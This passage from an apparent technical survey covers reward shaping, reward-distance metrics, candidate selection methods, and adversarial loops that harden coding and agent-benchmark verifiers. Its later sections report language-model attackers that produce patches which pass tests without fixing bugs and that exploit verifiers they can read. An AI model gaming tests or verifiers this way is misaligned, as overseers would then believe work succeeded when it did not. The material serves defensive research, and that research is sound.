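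For the second step, Skalse and colleagues show that one valid measure of size is the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest return that any policy can achieve. Using the same measure in the third step gives a distance that is easy to interpret. For each policy, we divide the task return by the task reward's range and the shaped return by the shaped reward's range, then subtract the second result from the first. The distance d is the gap between the highest and lowest of these differences over all policies.

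This distance limits how much a change of policy can reduce the task return. The subtracted value changes by at most d between two policies, so if the new policy has an equal or higher shaped return, its task return can fall by no more than d times the task reward's range.

For the corridor's 0.2 bonus, the range is 0.9 for the task reward and 1.28 for the shaped reward. The straight walk has a scaled return of 1 under both rewards, while looping has 0 under the task reward and 0.82 under the shaped reward, so d is 0.82. The limit is 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.74, which equals the worst loss from the linear program. Judged by its EPIC distance of 0.07, the same bonus would seem almost harmless.

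By the general theorem, if two rewards are a distance d apart under any STARC metric, a change of policy that keeps or raises the second reward's return can lower the first reward's return by at most U × d × (the range of the first reward's return), where the constant U depends on the environment and the metric. There is also a lower bound with a different constant, so when the distance is large, some such change substantially lowers the first reward's return. Any other distance with both properties is within constant factors of a STARC metric.

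EPIC has no bound of this kind. Its published bound depends on the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. The DARD distance between two rewards can be above zero even when their difference doesn't matter. In one example, three states form a ring and each leads only to the next. The two rewards are both zero on these moves and differ only on impossible ones, so every agent earns zero under either.

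Skalse and colleagues also measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of the best policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC metric. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. Even then, the distance would be a poor guide to the regret for some pairs.

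Estimates from samples are less reliable. In Reacher, the STARC estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by a random potential, although the correct distance was 0. It was 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. Random errors push the estimate up because the calculation adds absolute values. The estimates still ranked the test rewards as expected, so they can help a designer choose between candidates. But a designer couldn't use a cutoff on the estimated distance to decide whether to approve a shaping.

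### When most transitions are missing

A small set of recordings may not be enough to calculate EPIC's averages accurately, because they require rewards for transitions between many pairs of states, and most of those pairs may be missing. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with eight states and randomly chosen potentials. With all the transitions available, EPIC standardised one particular reward to the same value whatever the potentials, as it should. The value's standard deviation rose to 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when about three quarters were.

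Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds more averages to the standard form:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of the sampled transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ the states that follow those in S₂. The first three averages use mostly transitions that the data contains, but they leave some terms that depend on the potentials. The last four averages cancel those terms. The distance is again based on correlation.

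Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the leftover shaping, relative to the largest value the standard form could take. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that almost no transitions are missing from averages that follow the environment's normal order. SRRD has twice as many terms as the others, which raises its largest possible value and so makes its relative error look smaller. Because these are only upper limits, SRRD may not have the smallest error on a particular dataset.

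The experiments are more convincing. On a 20 × 20 grid, the researchers used sampled transitions to compare a reward with a potential-shaped version of it. The distance between the two should be zero. Across 200 trials at each sample size, SRRD's distance approached zero with less data than EPIC's or DARD's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 10% of the imaginable transitions could appear in the data. EPIC then did little better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD still performed well.

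Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in seven settings that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. With StarCraft's own score as the reward, for example, SRRD's accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. This shows that SRRD can distinguish between rewards using incomplete data, but the researchers didn't test whether it predicts how much task return an agent would lose by training on the wrong one.

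### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward with low error on its training data can still lead to high regret. A simpler check for a learned shaping, such as its average error on held-out data, may therefore not be enough.

In the corridor, suppose a network learns the task reward correctly except that it gives 0.5 for staying in cell 1. If only one in 1,000 transitions in the data is a stay in cell 1, the average error is 0.0005. But an agent trained on this reward would get a task return of zero, because it would go to cell 1 and stay there forever. Doing so gives a learned return of 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5, compared with 0.9 for walking to the goal.

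The average error weights each transition by how often it occurs in the data. But an agent trained to maximise the learned reward will more often reach the transitions where that reward is too high, so mistakes that are rare in the data become common during training. The same thing happened with Mirage, whose only fault was in a place the random agent rarely visited.

A small enough average error can rule out a particular mistake if the transition involved appears often enough in the data. Here, the goal remains the better choice from cell 1 only if the network assigns staying there a value below 0.1 per step. Because this transition makes up one thousandth of the data, an average error below 0.0001 would guarantee that. Rarer transitions require a smaller average error, and no average error is small enough to rule out a mistake on a transition that never appears in the data.

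Testing the reward on the agent that trained alongside it can miss the same fault. In PointMaze, an agent trained alongside a reward inferred from demonstrations scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the inferred reward scored −27.3 because they visited different transitions. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports similar failures for rewards learned from preferences, and finds that their severity can depend on the reward model's design and the recordings it learned from.

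### What the designer has to supply

The calculations differ greatly in how much the designer must know about the environment and in how large a problem they can handle.

| Calculation | Knowledge of the environment | Main limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle search | Every possible move | Work grows with states × moves |
| Linear program | All transition probabilities | One variable for every action in every state |
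| EPIC | A broad sample of transitions | Coverage of the states that matter |
| DARD | A sample and a model of the next state | Accuracy of the model |
| STARC | The ability to sample next states | Estimating the returns of a fixed policy |
| SRRD | Recorded transitions | More averaging than EPIC; gaps in the recordings |

The cycle search and the linear program are practical for small grids and simplified models of larger tasks. A robot arm with six joints, each at one of 100 angles, has 10¹² states before we count speeds. A designer could run either calculation on a coarse version of the arm, but a bonus that is safe there may still let the agent collect reward by moving back and forth between two positions that the coarse version treats as one.

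The sampled distances work for much larger tasks. In one simple control task, a rough EPIC calculation took 17 seconds. STARC needs more work because it requires estimating the returns of a fixed policy, usually by training a network. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this gives up part of the advantage of comparing rewards directly, since evaluating a policy can take about as much work as learning one. They leave the use of reward distances for language models to future work.

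All these calculations also need a trusted reference reward. For a hand-written shaping reward, the designer can use the task reward R, but the calculations won't reveal faults in R itself, such as the forgotten parcel.

If no trusted reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and looking for clusters. They argue that the rewards in a large cluster are more likely to be right, because different methods or datasets led to similar rewards. The argument is weaker if the rewards share a source of error, such as human judges who all make the same mistake.

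## What does trial training of several candidates show?

Cycle searches, linear programs and reward distances leave out the learning algorithm, so they can't show how fast an agent will learn from a shaping or which policy it will end up with. A designer can find out by training an agent on each candidate shaping and measuring its task return. In the corridor, a well-trained agent would loop under the bonus of 0.5 and score zero, while one trained with the potential-based repair would score 0.9. One trial of each would be enough to choose between them.

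Many designers already test candidate rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published on self-driving cars how they chose their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Newer methods automate the trials and waste less training on bad candidates, but a high trial score is weaker evidence of a good reward than it may seem.

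### Training on every candidate

Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, automates the simplest version of trial training. It trains an agent on each candidate reward, compares the agents on the task reward and keeps the best candidate. The language model then writes new candidates based on the results, and the search can cover hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations.

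Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested a small version of this selection in DoorKey and other grid worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three shaped rewards. The researchers trained an agent on each for 500 episodes, chose the best reward, and trained a new agent on it for 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | One generated reward | Best of three | Hand-written reward |
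|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 60.1% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |

Trial training is good at catching gross exploits. One generated reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it, much as the bicycle agent did, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Anyone who measured the agent's success rate would have rejected that reward, even without knowing why it failed.

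The trials should also include an agent with no shaping. In two other grid worlds, agents without shaping succeeded more often than agents with a generated reward (64.4% against 38.2% in LavaGap, and 27.2% against 19.9% in FourRooms). For a fair comparison, the unshaped agent should also get the extra training that the trials used. The extra training barely matters in DoorKey, where 4,500 episodes without shaping raised success only to 4.7%. But in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, training without shaping for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the average return from 453 to 882, far above that of any shaped agent.

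One trial per candidate may not be enough, because two agents trained on the same reward can learn very different policies. To separate the effect of the reward from random variation in training, Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five generated rewards with the same five random seeds, for 25 runs per task. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in DoorKey, 50% in KeyCorridor and only 7% in Hopper. The estimates are rough (the interval for KeyCorridor runs from 0 to 90%), but they suggest a single trial is informative in DoorKey and almost useless in Hopper.

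A designer can also ask the language model to repair a failed reward instead of choosing among several. Wang and colleagues gave the model each agent's results along with warnings about likely faults. This raised success in KeyCorridor to 86.7%, but part of the gain came from a general list of common mistakes in the prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt included the same list, revision made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons across three language models. A search that generated two candidates and then two revisions, guided only by the agents' results, averaged 98.4% success in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. Repeatedly repairing one candidate on the same budget averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, though both differences could be due to chance.

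### Sharing a training budget

Training every candidate to the end wastes most of the computation on rewards that the designer will discard. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead divide training into short turns and choose after each turn which candidate to train next. Each of their candidates is the whole reward that the agent trains on, so it needn't contain R as a separate term.

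1. Generate K candidates. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote them as Python code, and the researchers discarded any code that didn't run. Each candidate gets its own policy, and the pair makes up a "learner".
2. Choose one learner.
3. Train its policy on its own candidate reward for one turn, set at a hundredth of a full training run. The other policies stay as they are.
4. Measure the updated policy's return on the task reward R.
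5. Update the records used to choose the next learner, and go back to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, return the policy with the highest task return, together with its reward.

The difficult step is choosing which learner to train next. If the designer always picks the one performing best so far, a reward that gives quick early progress and then stalls can use up the whole training budget. If every learner gets equal turns, the best one may not get enough training.

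ORSO's preferred rule, regret balancing, gives each learner a coefficient d. After the learner has had n turns, d√n estimates its total regret, the task return it has lost so far by not being optimal. The learner with the lowest d√n gets the next turn. All learners start with the same d, so they initially take turns.

After each turn, the algorithm checks whether the guess is too low. Let û be the sum of the learner's measured task returns. The algorithm doubles d if

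û/n + d/√n + e(n) < the largest value of û′/n′ − e(n′) among all learners.

The allowance for measurement noise is e(n) = c√(ln(K ln n / δ)/n), where c is a constant and δ is the accepted chance of error. The left side adds the guessed average regret to the learner's average return, so it estimates the best possible return. If another learner has already averaged more than that, the guess must be wrong.

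Suppose two learners, A and B, have each had four turns, both with d = 1. A has averaged 0.2 and B has averaged 0.75. Ignoring the noise allowance, the left side for A is 0.2 + 1/2 = 0.7, which is less than 0.75, so A's coefficient d doubles to 2. A's guessed regret is now 2 × √4 = 4, while B's is 2. B therefore takes every turn until it has had 16, when its guessed regret also reaches 4. A bad candidate's turns become rare, but they continue in case it improves.

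### What ORSO guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the total regret of every learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

6d\*√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) ln(K ln T / δ)),

where T is the total number of turns and n\* is the number taken by the best learner. The coefficient d\* is that learner's own total regret divided by √n\*, or a fixed minimum if that is larger. No bad candidate can therefore waste much more than the best one loses while learning. However, if even the best candidate leads to a poor policy, its regret keeps growing and the bound grows with it. The guarantee compares ORSO with training on the best candidate alone, and doesn't promise that any candidate is good.

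The proof assumes that one learner is ahead throughout. After any equal number of turns, its total expected return must be at least as high as every other learner's, and its average return must keep rising. This excludes cases where a learner starts behind and later overtakes the others, although Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with two learning curves that cross in this way. An earlier theorem by Dann and colleagues covers regret balancing without this assumption, but its bound depends on the best learner's worst period, so a slow start permanently weakens the bound.

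Even under the assumption, the best learner is guaranteed only a modest share of the training. The proof shows that it gets at most one turn fewer than any other learner. If 16 learners share 1,500 turns, the best is guaranteed 93, just under one full training run. In practice it should get many more, because the algorithm keeps doubling the coefficients of weak learners.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs, shared among 4, 8 or 16 candidates. At the largest budget, ORSO's average task reward was 56% higher than that of Eureka-style selection, which trains every candidate for the same time. ORSO also matched or beat rewards written by experts, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards.

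The paper's claim of up to 8 times less compute comes from an estimate of training time. Eureka-style selection needed up to eight graphics processors in parallel to reach expert-level performance as quickly as ORSO did on one.

Much simpler rules, such as trying every candidate briefly and then committing to the best one, also did much better than training all candidates equally, so most of the gain may come from dropping bad candidates early, whichever rule is used. Regret balancing had a clearer advantage with 48 or 96 candidates for a simulated four-legged robot. It consistently found a good reward, while the greedier rules depended more on luck and on average didn't beat the expert reward.

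### Comparing candidates from one checkpoint

Early scores can also mislead because the best reward for a beginner may not be the best for a skilled agent. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing candidates at several stages of training. The researchers pause one agent and copy its policy, value estimates and optimiser state once for each candidate. They train each copy briefly on a different reward, then score all the copies on the same task measure. Because the copies start out identical, earlier experience can't explain any difference in their scores.

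Repeating the comparison at the same checkpoint shows whether the winner is stable. If one candidate wins at every reliable checkpoint, the designer uses it throughout. If a second candidate overtakes the first and stays ahead, the designer switches rewards at that point. If the results are ambiguous, the designer doesn't switch. The extra training grows with the number of checkpoints, the number of candidates and the length of each trial, so the method suits small sets of candidates, such as the three that Wu and colleagues used.

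They found that the rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak. In FrankaCabinet, where a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward for general progress, and a stable winner appeared only later. An untrained arm rarely gets near the end of the task, so differences between the rewards there rarely affect it. A designer who compared the candidates only once, at the start, could choose the wrong one with some confidence.

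The next table compares ways of using the hand-written candidates. "Peak" is the best success score during training, and "final" is the score at the end, both averaged over eight seeds.

| Training schedule | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of comparing candidates | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward, then a switch after a warm-up of 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
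| Dense reward, then a switch after a warm-up of 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Switch at 50, with a potential to smooth it | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The timed switch gave a final score about seven times higher, but that score was still low at 0.163, and all five schedules lost most of their peak performance. Extra training closed most of the gap in peak score but none of the gap in final score. Results varied so much between seeds that Wu and colleagues don't claim a general advantage.

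The poor result with a potential shows that a certificate doesn't guarantee good training results. The smoothing used the agent's old value estimates as potentials. Adding a fixed potential can't change which policy is best, but these estimates came from training on the earlier reward, so they could be a bad starting guess for the later one.

Results with rewards from a language model were mixed. In a pool with little filtering, switching at 50 raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639. In a more carefully curated pool, it raised the peak only from 0.145 to 0.207. When the researchers chose a schedule on one set of seeds and tested it on five others, the score was 0.800 for the first pool. For the curated pool, one table in the paper lists 0.298 and another lists 0.125, so it is unclear whether the chosen schedule helped.

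The winning candidate often changed during training in both pools. This casts doubt on ORSO's assumption that the same candidate leads throughout such tasks, but it isn't a direct test because ORSO trains each candidate's policy separately from the start. Simple rules that switched to whichever candidate currently looked best had peak scores between 0.051 and 0.113, worse than never switching.

The method is also of little use when a task is too easy or too hard. Every schedule reached the maximum score in an easier balancing task, and every schedule failed in a cube-stacking task, so the method could not rank them.

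### Learning how much weight a shaping deserves

Instead of choosing between candidates, an algorithm can learn how strongly to apply one. Wang and colleagues mention an early version by Hu and colleagues from 2020, which learns how to make use of a given shaping reward. In 2023, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proposed a method called BARFI, which trains the agent on

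w₁(s, a) + w₂(s)R(s, a) + w₃(s)F(s, a).

The weights w₂ and w₃ can differ between states, and w₁ is an additional learned reward. BARFI's inner search trains a policy on the blended reward, and its outer search adjusts the weights to raise that policy's return on the task reward alone. If F encourages behaviour that lowers this return, the outer search can reduce w₃ to zero or make it negative. It also favours rewards that still work with a low discount factor, because such rewards must give the agent useful feedback soon after each action.

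Retraining an agent for every small change in the weights would take too much computation, so BARFI calculates the effect of a change instead. Once the inner search has converged, no small change to the policy improves the blended return. For this to remain true when the weights change slightly, the policy must also change, and the condition determines how. Multiplying that change in the policy by its effect on task return gives the direction in which the outer search should move the weights.

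This calculation needs a policy that varies smoothly, as the corridor example shows. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent walks straight if the weight on the bonus is below about 0.54 and loops if it is higher. If the agent always follows the exact best policy, its task return jumps from 0.9 to 0 at that weight. Everywhere else the return is flat, so small changes in the weight give the outer search no guidance. Keeping some randomness in the policy would smooth out the jump. Gupta and colleagues assume that training converges to a fixed point at which the calculation is possible, and suggest regularising the policy to help.

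The experiments tested helpful and misleading shaping rewards in CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, and in Mountain Car, where a score of 1 is close to the best possible.

| Method | CartPole, helpful | CartPole, misleading | Mountain Car, helpful | Mountain Car, partly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add F directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Use F as a "potential" | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
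| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was slightly worse than simply adding a good shaping reward, but far safer when the shaping reward was bad. The second row isn't a fair test of potential-based shaping, because F in CartPole depended on the agent's action and the classic proof didn't apply. F gave a fixed reward for each correct action, so the difference γF(next) − F(now) penalised an agent for acting correctly twice in a row.

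In a grid world that gave 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central square, BARFI learned to penalise the central square, which stopped the agent from circling through it. This is useful evidence of robustness. However, because the outer search relies entirely on R, it can correct a bonus that conflicts with R but will just as readily remove one that made up for something R left out.

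### A bonus for speed

Bonuses can also do harm that appears only late in training. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small language model on a computer-security task in which a verifier checks for success. They compared a reward for success alone with versions that added a bonus for fewer rounds of interaction, for low running time, or for both. Every 100 training steps, they tested each agent on 100 runs of scenarios it hadn't trained on.

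| Reward | Success at the best checkpoint | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| With bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| With bonus for low running time | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Adding the bonus for fewer rounds lowered final success by 8 points, whether or not the reward also included the running-time bonus. But at the best checkpoints, the agent with this bonus succeeded within five rounds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent rewarded only for success. Normann and colleagues suggest that the bonus taught the agent to try familiar approaches before looking for evidence that they would work, which helped less in new scenarios. The running-time bonus didn't lower final success, so rewarding efficiency isn't always harmful.

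A speed bonus can give a less reliable agent a higher return, even if failed runs never earn the bonus. Suppose a success earns 1 plus a speed bonus of up to 1, and a failure earns nothing, so every success earns more than any failure. A careful agent that succeeds 83% of the time, with an average bonus of 0.25 per success, earns about 1.04 per run on average. A hasty agent that succeeds only 75% of the time, with an average bonus of 0.85 per success, earns about 1.39.

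With 100 test runs per checkpoint, chance alone could plausibly produce a single difference of 8 points. The same drop in both comparisons is more convincing, but Normann and colleagues appear to have trained only one agent per reward, so random variation between training runs could still explain part of it. A short trial would have missed the difference, because the best checkpoints of all four agents were within three points of one another. A trial on the training scenarios would also have missed it, because success there stayed high throughout.

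### How much of a winning score is luck?

Choosing the highest score favours lucky candidates. Suppose a designer tests 16 equally good candidates once each, and their scores are normally distributed around the same true value with a standard deviation σ. The highest score will on average be 1.77σ too high. With a σ of 5 percentage points, the winner would look almost 9 points better than it is. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03σ for 4 to about 2.5σ for 96.

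Running each candidate four times and averaging the scores would halve the error but take four times as much computation. Testing each candidate once, then retraining the winner with new seeds and reporting only the new scores, usually takes less. Wu and colleagues' test on separate seeds follows this principle. The new scores could still be disappointing, but selection would no longer inflate them.

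If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Under the same normal assumption, the fraction of the lead that should remain on a retest equals the share of the variation that comes from the rewards. A candidate that leads the average by 10 points after one trial would keep about 9.6 of them in DoorKey, 5 in KeyCorridor and less than 1 in Hopper, by Wang and colleagues' estimates. These figures are rough because success rates don't follow a normal distribution. A designer could still make the same estimate from a small grid of rewards and seeds before deciding how many repeats to run.

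Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the score. Normann and colleagues tested each agent at ten checkpoints. If all ten had been equally good, the best would still have looked about 5 points better than average. The fall from 88% to 83% for the plain reward could therefore be entirely due to selection. The fall from 90% to 75% with the bonus for fewer rounds is too large for selection alone to explain.

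### What the trials leave out

Trials cover only the policies that training produced. If ten runs on a candidate show no exploitation, the true exploitation rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence), because at that rate ten runs in a row would be clean about one time in 20. Detecting rarer exploits takes many more runs, unless the designer searches for them deliberately.

The trials also use one learning algorithm with one set of settings, and a reward tuned to those settings may fail with others. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a designer who kept raising the bonus until something went wrong might settle on 0.26, which passes every trial with a well-trained agent. The trials would give no warning that this bonus is close to failing. At γ = 0.91, looping returns 1.51 and the straight walk only 1.41.

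In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites a later study led by Booth and coauthored by Knox, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle gives overfitting and invalid task specifications as causes of bad design. Here, overfitting means fitting the reward to the conditions of the trials, as with the bonus of 0.26. Testing the chosen reward with a different algorithm, discount factor or episode length would help to reveal such overfitting.

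More trials can't correct a bad task reward. In ORSO's running tasks, for example, R measured only the distance covered, so a reward that produced a fast but ugly run would beat one that produced a slightly slower, steadier run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as a "nice" gait are difficult to write into R. Trying more candidates can make this problem worse, because if one of 96 rewards happens to lead an agent to a loophole in R, like the one the boat found in its lagoon, that reward will score highly and win.

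## What does attacking a reward before training show?

Ordinary training runs can easily miss a rare exploit. A designer can instead have an adversary, such as a language model, search for behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task. The designer then changes the reward to block what the adversary found and repeats the search. The largest tests of this method were on verifiers for coding tasks. Nobody appears to have tested shaping terms on a similar scale, so the results are only indirect evidence about shaping.

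### Attack, repair and attack again

In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5, an adversary would find looping, which has a higher shaped return than the straight walk. Suppose the designer responds by deducting 2 whenever the agent leaves cell 1. Looping now loses reward, but the deduction also applies to the step from cell 1 to the goal, so the straight walk returns only 0.05, while stopping in cell 1 returns 0.5. A second attack would reveal this new exploit, as would checking whether the straight walk still has the highest return.

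Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this process for verifiers, using three language-model agents.

1. A hacker tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read its earlier failures.
2. A fixer edits the verifier to reject the exploit. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
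3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the program undoes the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail or after a fixed number of rounds. It needs several rounds because many tasks have more than one weakness. In a task about setting up a virtual display, attackers found three ways to fake the result, and blocking any one of them would have left the other two.

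### Which lessons apply to shaping

An attack on a shaping reward is easier to score than an attack on a coding verifier. An agent that exploits a shaping reward does badly on the task reward R, so the designer only has to measure the agent's task return. A coding verifier usually supplies R itself, so a wrong program that passes exploits the gap between R and the intended objective, and an auditor has to work out whether a program that passed every test is wrong. Shaping rewards can also be easier to repair. Replacing a bonus with a potential-based one removes every exploit of that bonus if the proof's conditions hold, and no comparable form is known for test suites.

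The search itself needs little change to work on shaping. One simple attack trains an agent on F alone and compares its shaped return with an honest agent's. In the corridor, this agent learns to loop. With a bonus of 0.2, the attack fails at γ = 0.9 but succeeds at γ = 0.99. The linear program already finds the worst policy exactly in an environment this small, so attacks are more useful in environments too large for it.

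We should also expect the success of an attack on a shaped reward to depend on the attacker, and a careless repair to damage the reward, because neither problem is specific to code. The percentages apply only to particular test suites and don't measure how often designers write exploitable bonuses.

### Telling an exploit from a correct answer

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task contains a bug report from a real software project, a set of tests and a reference fix. The attacker was a language model that saw the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches (changes to the code) meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

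When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix, even if the attacker calls it an exploit. Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the reference fix, first by comparing their text, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments. For patches that still differed, a language model wrote a short program to run the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran this program twice with the reference fix, to discard inputs whose results varied by chance, and once with the attacker's patch. A patch counted as an exploit if its result differed from the reference fix's on any remaining input.

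This check lowered the share of hackable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%. The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks. Against the same tests, a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found exploits in more than twice as many tasks.

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the exploit fails on a case in the bug report |
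|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. When the model saw part of the fix, each run found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, so repeating the same attack found hackable tasks that a single run missed.

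The last column is the stricter measure. A patch can differ from the reference on an input that isn't in the bug report and still be a valid alternative. The bottom row is closest to ordinary training, where an agent doesn't see the reference fix. In that row, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix. The model may have remembered some of them, because the benchmark is public. The sample covers only two software projects, and a dozen inputs can't prove that two programs always behave alike.

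Rajan also checked recorded solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of 873 such solutions, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the task. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. In two other training sets, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases.

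An attack rate therefore doesn't predict how often agents will exploit a reward. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, a deliberate attack found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were judged wrong. Many wrong fixes are ordinary mistakes, such as a partial repair that the tests didn't catch. Training can still reinforce a mistake that earns full reward.

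### Repairs that reject correct work

It is easy to block an exploit with a test that also rejects correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch the exploits, then ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected this correct solution. Some had simple bugs, such as importing code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behavior. An agent trained with such tests would lose reward for doing the task correctly.

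Discarding those tests wasn't enough. Another language model judged whether each remaining test would block its exploit, and Rajan checked by running the tests. In 16 of the 42 cases where the judge said yes and execution could check the answer, the exploit passed the new test too. In an earlier run that didn't discard bad tests, the judge counted seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

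The reliable rule is to accept a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the exploit fails it when both are run. Rajan applied this rule to a larger set of 324 wrong fixes from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data and obtained working tests for 290. The checks aren't expensive. Those on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of computing. But they need careful code. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without an error message and ran the tests anyway.

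A verifier checked against only one reference solution may reject other honest solutions. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with one reference solution to save time. The fixer then blocked a standard way of submitting programs that the reference solution did not use. The final verifier rejected every attack in the test set, but it also rejected every honest solution from two leading models. After the researchers had the fixer relax two defences, the verifier accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and 92% of the other's, and still rejected every attack.

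Someone repairing a shaped reward similarly needs to check that the honest policy remains optimal and that an agent can still learn it. In theory, PBIM met the first condition on Montezuma's Revenge, but agents trained with it learned to stand still.

### How much repeated repair achieves

Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Language models given only the task descriptions found exploits in 323 of the tasks (16%). The researchers then ran their loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the repaired verifiers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

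On KernelBench, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%. All the tasks there share the same checking code, so a repair found on one task could protect the rest, and the tested version contained repairs from 13 tasks. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied collection, success fell only from 39% to 17%. When the attacker was given already documented exploits, success fell from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%.

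Most of the same researchers later improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first moved each verifier into a separate workspace that the agent can't change, with only the files needed for grading passing between the two. The loop then ran for up to 15 rounds, with a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, making the repairs. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired verifier had to accept a collection of known correct solutions and allow a fresh solver to succeed. The table gives success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

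| Attempt | Original verifier | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The loop greatly reduced exploitation while rejecting few legitimate solutions, but an attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded in most attempts. That attacker's success rate fell from 76.8% after two rounds to 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15, so later rounds helped less.

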